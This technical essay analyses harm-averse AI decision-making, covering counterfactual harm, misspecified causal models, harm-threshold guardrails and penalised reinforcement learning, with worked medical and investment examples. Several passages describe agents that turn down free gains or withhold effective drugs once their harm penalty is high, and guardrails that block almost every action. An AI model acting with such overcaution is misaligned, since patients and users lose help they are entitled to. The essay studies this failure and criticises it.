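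Errors about the default can also persist for a long time. Suppose a doctor with λ = 1 must choose between treatment 1, which saves 80% of patients and harms nobody, and a new drug that saves 86% and kills the other 14% through an allergic reaction. If the allergy is independent of whether a patient would recover untreated, the new drug's expected harm is 0.14 times the untreated survival rate. Her model puts that rate at 50%, so the harm is 0.07, which outweighs the gain of 0.06, and she chooses treatment 1. If the true rate is 40%, the harm is only 0.056 and she should choose the new drug. She won't discover the error from her own patients, because she treats them all. A doctor who maximised expected utility could choose between the two treatments without knowing the untreated survival rate.

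*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) draws a similar distinction for agents that make a series of decisions. Statistical uncertainty is about the probabilities that each action will lead to each new state, which researchers estimate from limited records. Causal uncertainty is about what would have happened in the same case after a different action, and it remains even if researchers know those probabilities exactly.

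A model that describes how one patient would respond at a single step has to list her next state for every combination of current state and action. With ten states and two actions, there are 10²⁰ possible lists, and the records don't determine how common each one is. Many researchers simply pick one causal model, and Lally and colleagues warn that this can lead to invalid conclusions.

Common assumptions about how a person's outcomes under two treatments are related contradict one another. Richens and colleagues describe independence as the standard assumption in clinical trials, whereas Sawant and Stensrud note that other researchers assume people keep the same outcome rank under both treatments.

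### The $10 trade with the wrong pairing

Alice's investment shows how much this choice can matter. Her return has a standard deviation of $100 with or without the $10 trade, and the trade does no harm because the same market conditions determine her return in both cases.

Now suppose the assistant's model treats the two returns as independent. This could happen if a programmer simulated each option separately, with fresh random numbers each time. The model still predicts the right distribution of returns for each option. But the difference between the two returns now has a standard deviation of $100 × √2, or about $141, instead of zero. The formula for normal noise gives

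E[h] = 141.4 × φ(0.0707) − 10 × Φ(−0.0707) ≈ $51.56

The expected benefit rises to $61.56, so the trade still adds $10 on average. But the agent accepts it only if $10 exceeds λ times $51.56, so an agent with λ above about 0.19 turns down the free money.

Almost none of this harm comes from the trade. The model would assign an expected harm of $56.42 even to a trade that added nothing, because it would still compare one random return with another. Leaving the investment alone has no such harm only because it is the default, which the model compares with itself. An agent with λ = 1 would therefore refuse a trade that guaranteed a gain of less than about $39.

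If the assistant can also multiply or cancel the investment, an agent with the correct pairing makes the trade once λ is above 11.94. An agent that models the returns as independent multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is below about 10.3 and otherwise leaves it alone, so it never makes the trade for λ ≥ 0. Richens and colleagues criticised the variance-averse agent for the same behaviour.

We can also consider pairings between these two. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the pairing by a correlation ρ, which data can't determine, and recommends trying a range of values. For the $10 trade, assuming the two returns are jointly normal, the results are:

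| Assumed correlation ρ | How often Alice ends up worse off | Expected harm | Agent prefers the trade to the default if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | $0 | λ has any value of zero or more |
| 0.99 | 24% | $2.00 | λ is below 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 41% | $13.29 | λ is below 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 46% | $35.09 | λ is below 0.28 |
| 0 | 47% | $51.56 | λ is below 0.19 |
| −1 | 48% | $74.89 | λ is below 0.13 |

A small departure from perfect correlation is enough to change a very harm-averse agent's decision. The harm rate, or how often people do worse, rises especially quickly. In the formula that *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives for normal outcomes, a treatment with the same average outcome as the reference treatment has a harm rate of 50%, unless every patient would have the same outcome with both. With a penalty of β = 3, the agent would subtract 1.5 points from that treatment's score.

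### When a harmful action looks harmless

The opposite error leads the assistant to underestimate harm. Suppose a broker offers to swap Alice's investment for another one, whose return has a mean of $110 and a standard deviation of $100 and is independent of hers. The assistant's model wrongly uses the same random number for both investments, so the swap looks identical to the $10 trade, with an expected harm of zero. The expected harm is actually $51.56, and there is a 47% chance that Alice will end up with less than her old investment would have paid.

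An agent with λ = 12 that knew this would score the swap at 110 − 12 × 51.56, or about −509, and keep the old investment, which scores 100. With the wrong model, it scores the swap at 110 and accepts. The new investment's returns will then match the model's predictions, so they will give the agent no reason to change its mind.

Alice could still find the mistake by looking up what her old investment later earned, but doctors have no record of how a treated patient would have done without treatment.

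The harm figures in the aripiprazole dose study depend on the same kind of assumption. Richens and colleagues assume that each patient's random noise is the same at every dose. Under that assumption, the expected harm at the most effective dose is only 0.0053 points, compared with an average improvement of 10.4 points.

If the noise were instead independent at different doses, with a standard deviation of 18 to 29 points as in the trials, the expected harm at that dose would be between 5.9 and 11.8 points, over a thousand times as much. An agent would then withhold the drug completely, whether its λ was 100 or 2. The noise is probably partly independent, because some causes of a patient's symptoms are the same at every dose but her response to the drug isn't. The trials can't show how independent it is, since they recorded each patient's result at only one dose.

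### How much can a wrong model cost?

Let V(a) be the true score of action a, which is its expected utility minus λ times its expected harm. If a wrong model makes the agent's estimates of expected utility off by at most d and its estimates of expected harm off by at most e, then its estimate of any score is off by at most d + λe.

Let a* be the action that is really best, and let â be the one that the agent picks. At worst, the agent underestimates the score of a* by d + λe and overestimates the score of â by the same amount. It picks â only if the estimated score of â is at least as high as that of a*. Therefore

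V(a*) − V(â) ≤ 2(d + λe)

If one of the two actions is the default, the limit falls to 2d + λe, because the default's harm is zero in every model. In the swap example, d is zero, e is $51.56 and λ is 12, so the limit is about $619. The agent actually loses $609, measured in harm-penalised utility, so the limit can be close to the loss from a wrong model.

More data can make d as small as we like, but e may stay large. For either of the original treatments, even a perfect trial is consistent with any harm from 0 to 0.2, so even the midpoint estimate, 0.1, could be wrong by 0.1 however many patients took part. When the agent compares the two drugs, the limit on its loss is therefore 0.2 at λ = 1 and 2 at λ = 10, and a loss of 2 is twice the difference in utility between everyone surviving and everyone dying.

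When λ = 0, errors in the agent's estimate of harm don't affect its choices. Raising λ as a precaution makes those choices depend more on the harm estimate, which is the number the agent is least able to check.

The errors can add up over a series of decisions. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting λ times the expected harm from the reward at each step. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, an error of e at every step can total e/(1 − γ), which is 100e when γ is 0.99. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves an upper bound on the loss of its learning method, and part of that bound comes from the error in the estimated harm. More records reduce that error only if the assumed correlation ρ is right.

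### Searching finds the mistakes

An agent that compares many options will tend to pick one whose harm it underestimates. Suppose it has 100 trades to choose from, each with the same expected return and a true expected harm of $50. The agent's estimates of harm are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of $10.

The agent picks the trade with the lowest estimate of harm. On average, that estimate will be about $25, but Alice should expect $50 of harm. The estimate would be about $35 with 10 trades and $18 with 1,000, and the expected harm would still be $50. Although the estimates are unbiased across all the trades, the estimate for the chosen trade is biased low.

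A larger λ makes this worse. Suppose the 100 trades also differ in expected return, with a standard deviation of $10. If the agent knows these returns exactly, it underestimates the harm of its chosen trade by these amounts on average:

| λ | Average underestimate of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2.50 |
| 1 | $18 |
| 10 | $25 |

The agent's errors about harm have little influence on its choice when λ is small, because it mostly looks for high returns. When λ is large, it mostly looks for low estimates of harm, some of which are low by mistake.

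Errors about the pairing may be systematic. If the assistant's model uses the same random number for every investment, every swap into an investment with the same standard deviation and a higher mean looks harmless. The assistant will prefer any such investment with a mean above $110 to the genuine $10 trade, and the more investments it examines, the more likely it is to find one.

### A guarantee that holds only inside the model

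The guarantee that a harm-averse agent never takes a strictly harmful action covers only harm calculated with the agent's own causal model. Suppose the agent believes it is in environment A, where treatment 1 harms nobody, but is really in environment B, where treatment 1 is strictly harmful. It will then give treatment 1 at any positive λ.

If the environment changed from A to B while the agent was working, retraining on new outcomes would give it no reason to switch drugs. The guarantee still holds after such a change only if someone updates the causal model using other evidence, such as patients' causes of death.

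Other changes can expose differences between models that used to agree completely. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, which we can call X and Y. The result also depends on the patient's blood pressure. Two causal models agree about how every patient would fare with either treatment. Then the system begins to treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a set level:

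| | Before, both models | After, model 1 | After, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good results with X | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Good results with Y | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Patients harmed by X, with Y as the default | 20% | 0% | 60% |

The earlier data can't be used to tell which model is right, so a system could have learned either. It would recommend X for the new patients under one model and Y under the other. The models now predict different results for each treatment, so the error isn't only about the pairing. New data would reveal which model is wrong, but only after some patients had received a treatment.

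Richens and colleagues acknowledge that harm-averse agents remain vulnerable to misspecified models. They are hopeful about neural networks that learn to answer counterfactual questions approximately, as people do. One such network generates the brain scan that a patient with multiple sclerosis would have had without the disease. Comparing the health predicted from this scan with the health predicted from her real one would give an estimate of how much the disease has harmed her.

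Researchers can check whether the generated scans resemble those of healthy people, but not whether this patient's scan would have looked like that if the patient had been healthy. Simulations are an exception, as Richens and colleagues point out, because researchers know all the random factors and can rerun the same case with a different action. They can then measure the harm inside the simulation, but the simulation may still pair the outcomes of the two actions differently from the real world.

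### How much harm does the agent think it does?

People who oversee an AI system might want to know whether it believes it is harming anyone. Bellot and colleagues study how much an observer can infer from a system's decisions and their results without seeing its internal model. They call a system grounded if its model correctly predicts the distribution of outcomes for every decision. The harm the system perceives is the expected harm according to its own model.

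If the system is grounded and the only two outcomes have utilities 0 and 1, the harm it perceives can be anywhere in the range consistent with the results of a perfect trial. For either of the original treatments, that range is 0 to 0.2. Two systems could therefore give the same drug to the same patients with the same results, while one believes the drug kills nobody who would have lived and the other believes it kills a fifth of all patients who take it.

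(The formula in the published theorem would give a range of 0.3 to 0.5 instead. That can't be right, because only 20% of patients die on either drug. The published formula gives the range for the share who would survive either way.)

The range is wider if the system is only approximately grounded. If its beliefs about each survival rate could be wrong by 10 percentage points, it might estimate the harm to be as high as 0.3.

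Bellot and colleagues assume that the system maximises expected utility, so its beliefs about harm don't affect what it does. We can learn more from a harm-averse agent if we know its λ. Suppose an agent with λ = 3 gives a drug that raises survival from 50% to 80%. The gain of 0.3 must be at least three times the harm the agent perceives, so it perceives a harm of at most 0.1. If the agent withholds the drug, it perceives a harm of at least 0.1. But if we don't know λ, we can't tell whether an agent that withholds the drug believes the drug is dangerous or is just very averse to harm.

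### Imperfect world models

A model that gets the numbers wrong might still rank an agent's options correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies when this is possible for agents that make a series of decisions. Here, a world model gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The paper calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some policy above another that is actually better.

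The main theorem implies that almost every imperfect model is exploitable. Suppose the agent can vary its action probabilities at least slightly in every direction. Then the model either ranks all policies in their true order or ranks some pair in the wrong order, unless all the policies are equally good in the model or in reality.

The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the expected reward in the model but lowers it in reality, the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. If no change does this, the two expected rewards always rise and fall together, and the paper proves that the model and reality must then rank all policies the same way. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies close to the best, so an agent can't avoid the problem by ignoring bad policies.

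The theorem shows only that the model ranks some pair of policies wrongly. The agent may not choose the worse policy, and the difference between the two may be tiny. The paper therefore also examines when a model can be badly wrong about a pair, meaning that one policy is better by more than ε in the model and the other is better by more than ε in reality.

Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. Let δ be the largest error that the model makes about the probability of any set of next states. No pair is wrong by more than ε as long as the effective horizon is no longer than the safe horizon

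H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

We can rearrange this to find the largest possible reversal at a given effective horizon T, which is δT(T − 1)/(1 + δ(T − 1)):

| Effective horizon | Highest possible total reward | Largest reversal if δ = 0.1% | Largest reversal if δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 9.0 | 49.7 |

A model with 1% errors is fairly safe for planning ten steps ahead. At 100 steps, it could favour one policy by almost 50 points when the other is actually better by almost 50 points. These are worst cases, and most models with errors of that size would do better.

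The safe horizon doesn't protect a harm-averse agent, because δ measures only errors about what happens next. If δ is zero, the safe horizon is infinite and the model ranks every policy correctly by expected reward. But δ is zero between environments A and B, where the two treatments have opposite rankings for any positive λ, so an agent that predicts every survival rate perfectly can still rank the treatments wrongly.

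The paper's general theorem applies to errors about harm because it covers wrong reward functions as well as wrong world models. An agent that subtracts a wrong estimate of harm from its reward at each step is maximising a wrong reward function. With the same exceptions as before, the error either leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged or reverses the order of at least two of them. Planning fewer steps ahead limits the damage from errors about what happens next, but a harm-averse agent with the wrong pairing can choose the wrong treatment even when it makes only one decision.

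## How can an agent choose when it does not know which model is right?

In a puzzle by the philosopher Frank Jackson, Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. One will very likely relieve the condition without fully curing it. One of the other two would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns a cure a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. Each risky drug then has an expected utility of 0, so Jill should prescribe the partial remedy, even though she is certain that one of the others would be better.

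We can change the puzzle so that Jill's choice involves harm. Suppose the default action is no treatment, which gives the patient a utility of 5. Jill has two causal models and thinks them equally likely. In one, a red pill raises the patient's utility to 10 and a blue pill lowers it to 0. In the other, the two pills' effects are swapped. In both models, a white pill gives 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise.

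### Averaging over the models

Jill can work out the harm-penalised utility of each option in each model, then average. With λ = 1 the scores are:

| | Red pill works | Blue pill works | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White pill | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| No treatment | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Red pill | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Blue pill | −5 | 10 | 2.5 |

The white pill has an expected utility of 9 and an expected harm of 0.5, because one time in ten it leaves the patient 5 units worse off. It has the best average score until λ reaches 8, when giving no treatment scores equally well.

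Yet the white pill is strictly harmful in both models. In one model, the red pill would do more good than the white pill and no harm, and in the other, the blue pill would. Jill is therefore certain that her best choice is strictly harmful. If she refused every option that might be strictly harmful, she could only leave the patient untreated, giving up 4 units of expected utility to avoid half a unit of expected harm.

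We therefore shouldn't require someone who doesn't know the true model to avoid actions that are strictly harmful in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what a person ought to do given all the facts from what she ought to do given her evidence. Whether an action is strictly harmful depends on the facts, but Jill has to choose using only her evidence.

Jill still has a weaker guarantee when she averages over her models. She treats the question of which model is right as one more background factor, which combines her two models into a single larger one. The dominance theorem applies to that larger model, so she will never pick an action if another has at least as much average utility and less average harm. This does not rule out the white pill, whose average utility of 9 is higher than that of any other action.

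An agent that does not know which model is right has to average the expected harms across models, not the survival rates. Suppose that 90% of patients survive with or without a drug in one model and 10% do in the other, and that within each model the outcomes with and without the drug are independent. The expected harm is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in both models, so the average is also 0.09. An agent that first averaged the survival rates to 50% and then assumed independence would get 0.25.

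The harder problem is assigning probabilities to the models. Jill could learn which pill works by looking at other patients. But environments A and B from earlier have the same survival rates, so survival data can't distinguish them. Treatment 1 harms nobody in A and 20% of patients in B, while treatment 2 harms 10% in both. If p is the probability of B, the average harm of treatment 1 is 0.2p, and a harm-averse agent picks treatment 1 if p is below a half.

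Under Bayes' rule, data change the relative probability of two models only if one of them predicted the data better. A and B predict survival equally well, so p stays where it started no matter how many patients there are. Two doctors who start with p at 0.4 and 0.6 will keep choosing different drugs until one of them learns more about how the drugs work.

### Penalising the greatest possible harm

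Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without the true causal model could penalise the greatest harm that the data allow. They point out that this guarantees the agent's chosen ratio of benefit to harm, λ. The agent leaves the default only if the gain in expected utility exceeds λ times this upper bound. The true harm can't be larger than the bound, so the gain also exceeds λ times the true harm.

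(Their appendix gives a version of the bound for a patient who has died, but with a ratio upside down. For a death under treatment 2 it gives a harm of at most 0.4, when the true figure in their own model is 0.5. With the ratio the right way up, the limit is 1.)

The guarantee covers only comparisons with the default. Kallus's upper bound is 0.2 for both of the original treatments, so the agent may pick treatment 2, the more harmful of the two in the original model.

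Breaking the tie doesn't help much. If p₀ is the survival rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with a drug, the drug's score is

p₁ − λ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}

This rises with p₁ and depends on nothing else about the drug. An agent that uses the bound therefore ranks drugs by survival rate, just as an agent that ignores harm would, and the penalty affects only whether it treats at all. For example, if treatment 2 saved 80.1% of patients, it would beat treatment 1 at every λ.

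It is very cautious on that decision, because the agent withholds both drugs once λ exceeds 1.5. The same agent would be willing to give either drug at λ = 2 if it had full knowledge of the original model.

The rule sacrifices less when the agent has better information. The blood test in the earlier example cut the greatest possible harm of a drug from 0.2 to 0.1, which would raise the limit on λ from 1.5 to 3.

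### Worst cases and regret

An agent using the maximin rule chooses the action whose worst-case score is highest. If the agent knows the survival rates and is unsure only about how outcomes are paired, this is the same as penalising the greatest possible harm. If its models disagree about more than that, a very unlikely model can determine the choice.

Suppose Jill adds a third model, with a probability of 1%, in which every pill reduces the patient's utility to 0. The white pill's average score falls only from 8.5 to about 8.4. But its worst score is now −5, so under maximin Jill should leave the patient untreated. This would be true even if the third model had a probability of one in a billion, so the choice depends heavily on which models she includes.

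The minimax-regret rule is less extreme. An action's regret in a model is the difference between its score and the best score available in that model, and the agent picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose it is deciding whether to give one drug, which raises expected utility by g and has an expected harm somewhere between L and H. If it gives the drug, its regret could be as large as λH − g. If it withholds the drug, its regret could be as large as g − λL. It therefore gives the drug if

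g > λ(L + H)/2

In other words, it acts as if the harm were in the middle of the range. For either of the original treatments on its own, the gain is 0.3 and the harm is between 0 and 0.2:

| Rule | Harm used in the decision | Agent gives the drug if |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with harms of 0 and 0.2 equally likely | 0.1 | λ is below 3 |
| Greatest possible harm, or maximin | 0.2 | λ is below 1.5 |
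| Minimax regret | 0.1 | λ is below 3 |

Minimax regret can also favour treating only some of the patients. If the agent treats a share q, its largest possible regrets are q(λH − g) and (1 − q)(g − λL), and it minimises the larger of the two by making them equal. In this example q = 1.5/λ for any λ above 1.5, so an agent with λ = 2 treats three-quarters of patients. If both drugs are available and λ = 1, it gives each drug to half of the patients. This halves the largest regret from 0.2 to 0.1, but if one drug is worse, half of the patients get it.

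Regret has its own flaw, because adding an option that the agent doesn't choose can change its decision. Suppose giving no treatment scores 5 in both of two models, and a drug scores 8 in the first and 3 in the second. The largest regret is 3 for no treatment and 2 for the drug, so the agent gives the drug. If a second drug becomes available that scores 0 in the first model and 9 in the second, the largest regrets become 4 for no treatment, 6 for the first drug and 8 for the second, so the agent switches to no treatment.

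This breaks contraction consistency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the axioms of expected utility. If an option is a permissible choice from a set, it should still be permissible after another option is removed. Averaging over models satisfies this condition.

### A budget for harm

Instead of setting λ, a policymaker could limit how many people a change might harm. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) look for the change that raises the average outcome most while keeping the greatest possible harm within a limit. The default for each person is the treatment she currently receives. They consider it unrealistic to demand that a population-wide policy harm nobody.

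With two possible outcomes, they prove that an optimal plan moves people straight to the best treatment for their group and puts some groups ahead of others. A group's priority is its gain from switching divided by the greatest harm that switching could do. In their example, there are two kinds of patient and three treatments, which makes six subgroups of equal size. Two subgroups already receive the best treatment for them. If each subgroup has 100 people, the other four look like this:

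| Subgroup | Good results now | Good results after switching | Gain | Greatest possible harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 2, treatment 0 | 55 | 95 | 40 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Kind 2, treatment 1 | 65 | 95 | 30 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Kind 1, treatment 0 | 15 | 65 | 50 | 15 | 3.3 |
| Kind 1, treatment 2 | 20 | 65 | 45 | 20 | 2.25 |

Suppose the limit is 15 people harmed out of the 600. Switching the first two subgroups produces 70 more good results and harms at most 10 people. The policymaker can then switch a third of the next subgroup, which produces about 17 more good results and harms at most 5 more people. If she had started with the subgroup that gains most, she would have reached the limit with only 50 more good results.

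Setting a limit is closely related to penalising the greatest possible harm. An agent with that penalty switches any subgroup whose priority is above λ, so a limit of 15 people corresponds to λ = 3.3. The limit may be easier to discuss in public than λ, but somebody still has to choose it.

The order of the subgroups also depends on how the policymaker assumes each person's outcomes under two treatments are related. Assuming they are not negatively correlated makes the greatest possible harm smaller and changes the four priorities to 14.5, 9.2, 9.5 and 6.4, so the second and third subgroups swap places.

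Scauda and colleagues also apply the idea to Mueller and Pearl's drug, which kills some men but no women. They think it uncontroversial that women should get the drug first if there isn't enough for everyone, but they don't try to settle whether men should get it.

### Bounds across a list of theories

An agent that judges actions by their worst case needs a way to exclude far-fetched models. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose one for AI systems. They study guardrails, which block an action if its estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. The guardrail starts with a list of theories about the world, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as data come in.

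Averaging the theories' estimates of harm can understate the danger if the true theory has a low probability and is the only one that predicts harm. Using the highest estimate from any theory would be safe, but any implausible theory could then block any action. As a compromise, the main rule ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories kept.

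For example, suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Probability | Share of the combined probability so far | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 100% | 1% |
| Second | 30% | 33% | 5% |
| Third | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The average estimate is 6.1%. With α = 0.2, the guardrail drops the third theory and uses 5%, which is below the average. With α = 0.05, it keeps all three and uses 40%.

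Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm. If the three theories started equally likely, a 90% guarantee requires α to be below 0.033, so the guardrail has to use the 40% figure. The theorem also requires the true theory to be on the list from the start.

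If the data are independent samples from a fixed source, a simpler rule eventually works, though the result doesn't specify how much data is enough. The guardrail multiplies each theory's current probability by its estimate of harm, then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product. In the example, that is again the third theory.

They tested the rules in a game where an agent repeatedly picks one of ten actions for up to 25 turns. Higher rewards are better, but the game explodes if a single reward is too high. The expected rewards depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 theories. The results over 10,000 games show how hard it is to set the level of caution:

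- With α close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent often died.
- With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward.
- With α in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.

All the theories started out equally likely, so a 90% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.0001, well within the range where the agent can do almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. A low threshold for each action also doesn't guarantee safety. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when the threshold was 10%, because an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, has a 93% chance of dying.

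They define harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a death. Unlike counterfactual harm, this definition doesn't involve a default action. Both original treatments have a 20% probability of harm, and leaving the patient untreated has a 50% probability. A guardrail with a threshold of 10% would block all three options, but the doctor has to choose one. A guardrail based on counterfactual harm would always allow at least the default action.

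They allow other definitions of the event, so we could define it as a patient dying who would have lived without treatment. Environments A and B are then two theories that survival data cannot tell apart. If they start out equally likely, a cautious guardrail never rules either out. It assigns a harm of 0.2 to treatment 1 and 0.1 to treatment 2, so with a threshold between the two it allows only treatment 2, which is strictly harmful if A is true.

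### Harm over many steps

A doctor treating a long illness makes many decisions, and each affects the patient's condition at the next one. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by collecting rewards, the Bellman equation expresses the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. Richens and colleagues add a harm penalty:

Q(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) [R(a, s, s′) − λh(a, s, s′) + γW(s′)]

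Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state and R is the reward. W(s′) is the average of Q in s′ under the agent's policy, and γ is the weight on the next step relative to this one. The harm h is the amount by which the default action's reward in state s would have exceeded the agent's reward at this step.

Because h covers only one step, it misses delayed harm. Suppose a pill makes no difference to how a patient feels today but leaves one patient in ten permanently ill from tomorrow. Today's reward is the same as without the pill, so today's harm is zero. From tomorrow, the equation compares the agent's actions with the default action for a patient who is already ill, so the harm is also zero. The agent still counts the illness as an ordinary loss of reward, but λ has no effect on how much that loss counts.

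The equation can also count harm when there is none overall. Suppose an operation lowers a patient's utility by 5 units this year and raises it by 10 next year, with γ = 1. She ends up 5 units better off, but the equation counts a harm of 5 in the first year, so an agent with λ above 1 refuses to operate.

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, avoid the first problem by comparing whole futures. They train simulated vehicles, for which a crash may become unavoidable several steps before it happens. After each step, their method reruns the next few steps under a default policy, such as braking as hard as possible, with the same random factors, and estimates what would happen after that. It counts harm only if the vehicle breaks a safety limit by more than the default would have, so the vehicle isn't penalised for a crash that braking couldn't have prevented. They require this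 harm to be zero and raise the penalty during training until the vehicle complies, instead of subtracting a penalty with a fixed λ.

They tested this on a rover driving round a U-shaped track with uncertain grip, and on a tractor-trailer that had to park. For each task, these are the results of their best harm-based version and of two existing methods:

| | Rover reaches its goal safely | Rover does harm | Trailer parks safely | Trailer does harm |
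|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best harm-based version | 99% | 2% | 93% | 11% |
| Direct Behavior Specification | 95% | 6% | 90% | 18% |
| Instantaneous Constrained RL | 93% | 9% | 89% | 20% |

The requirement of zero harm was not fully met, but the improvement is clear. The version that limited the probability of harm worked best for the rover, while the version that limited the size of harm worked best for the trailer. Vaskov and colleagues had access to the simulator and all its random factors, so they could measure harm directly and avoid the question of which model is right.

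### Learning from patients' records

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers the more common case, where an agent has only records of past decisions. The agent maximises the sum of its penalised outcomes over all steps, with later steps counting for less. The researcher can fix the reference action in advance or take it from an existing policy, in which case the agent looks for a safer version of what doctors already do. This objective again defines harm by a comparison within one step, so it has the same trouble with delayed harm.

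The method first estimates the harm rate of each recorded decision and subtracts β times that rate from the recorded outcome. It then runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the adjusted records, so it is easy to add to existing systems. But estimating the harm rate relies on strong assumptions. The records must include everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the result, and the researcher must supply the correlation ρ between a patient's outcomes under two treatments.

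In simulations, the researchers knew both outcomes and so could check the true harm. The test with linear equations gave these results:

| Penalty β | Total outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| 0.7 | 1.402 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |

The smallest penalty reduced harm by 44% and the outcome by less than 2%. Raising β above 0.5 as a precaution would have made patients worse off, because the outcome kept falling while harm fell no further. With β at 0.7 or more, the agent got worse outcomes than a policy that chose at random, which achieved 1.548, although the agent did less harm. The agent also used a ρ of 1, which was correct in the simulation but which nobody could have learned from real records.

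For the synthetic HIV patients, the researchers tried ρ at 0, 0.5 and 1 and β at 3, 5 and 7. Compared with a policy that ignored harm, the harm-averse policies reduced the estimated harm rate by 51% to 76% and lowered the expected outcome by 6% to 19%. They also had better expected outcomes and lower harm rates than the treatment in the records, which had an outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 0.383.

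Part of these results' apparent robustness to ρ may be an error. The policy that ignores harm has a reported harm rate of 0.268 at all three values of ρ, but according to the paper's formula, the rate should change with ρ unless the treatments being compared have equal average outcomes. The researchers may have calculated this baseline figure once and reused it, in which case some of the reported reductions are wrong. The learned policies' harm rates were also calculated with the same kind of model used to train them, so a mistake about ρ would affect both the agent's choices and the figures used to judge whether those choices are safe.
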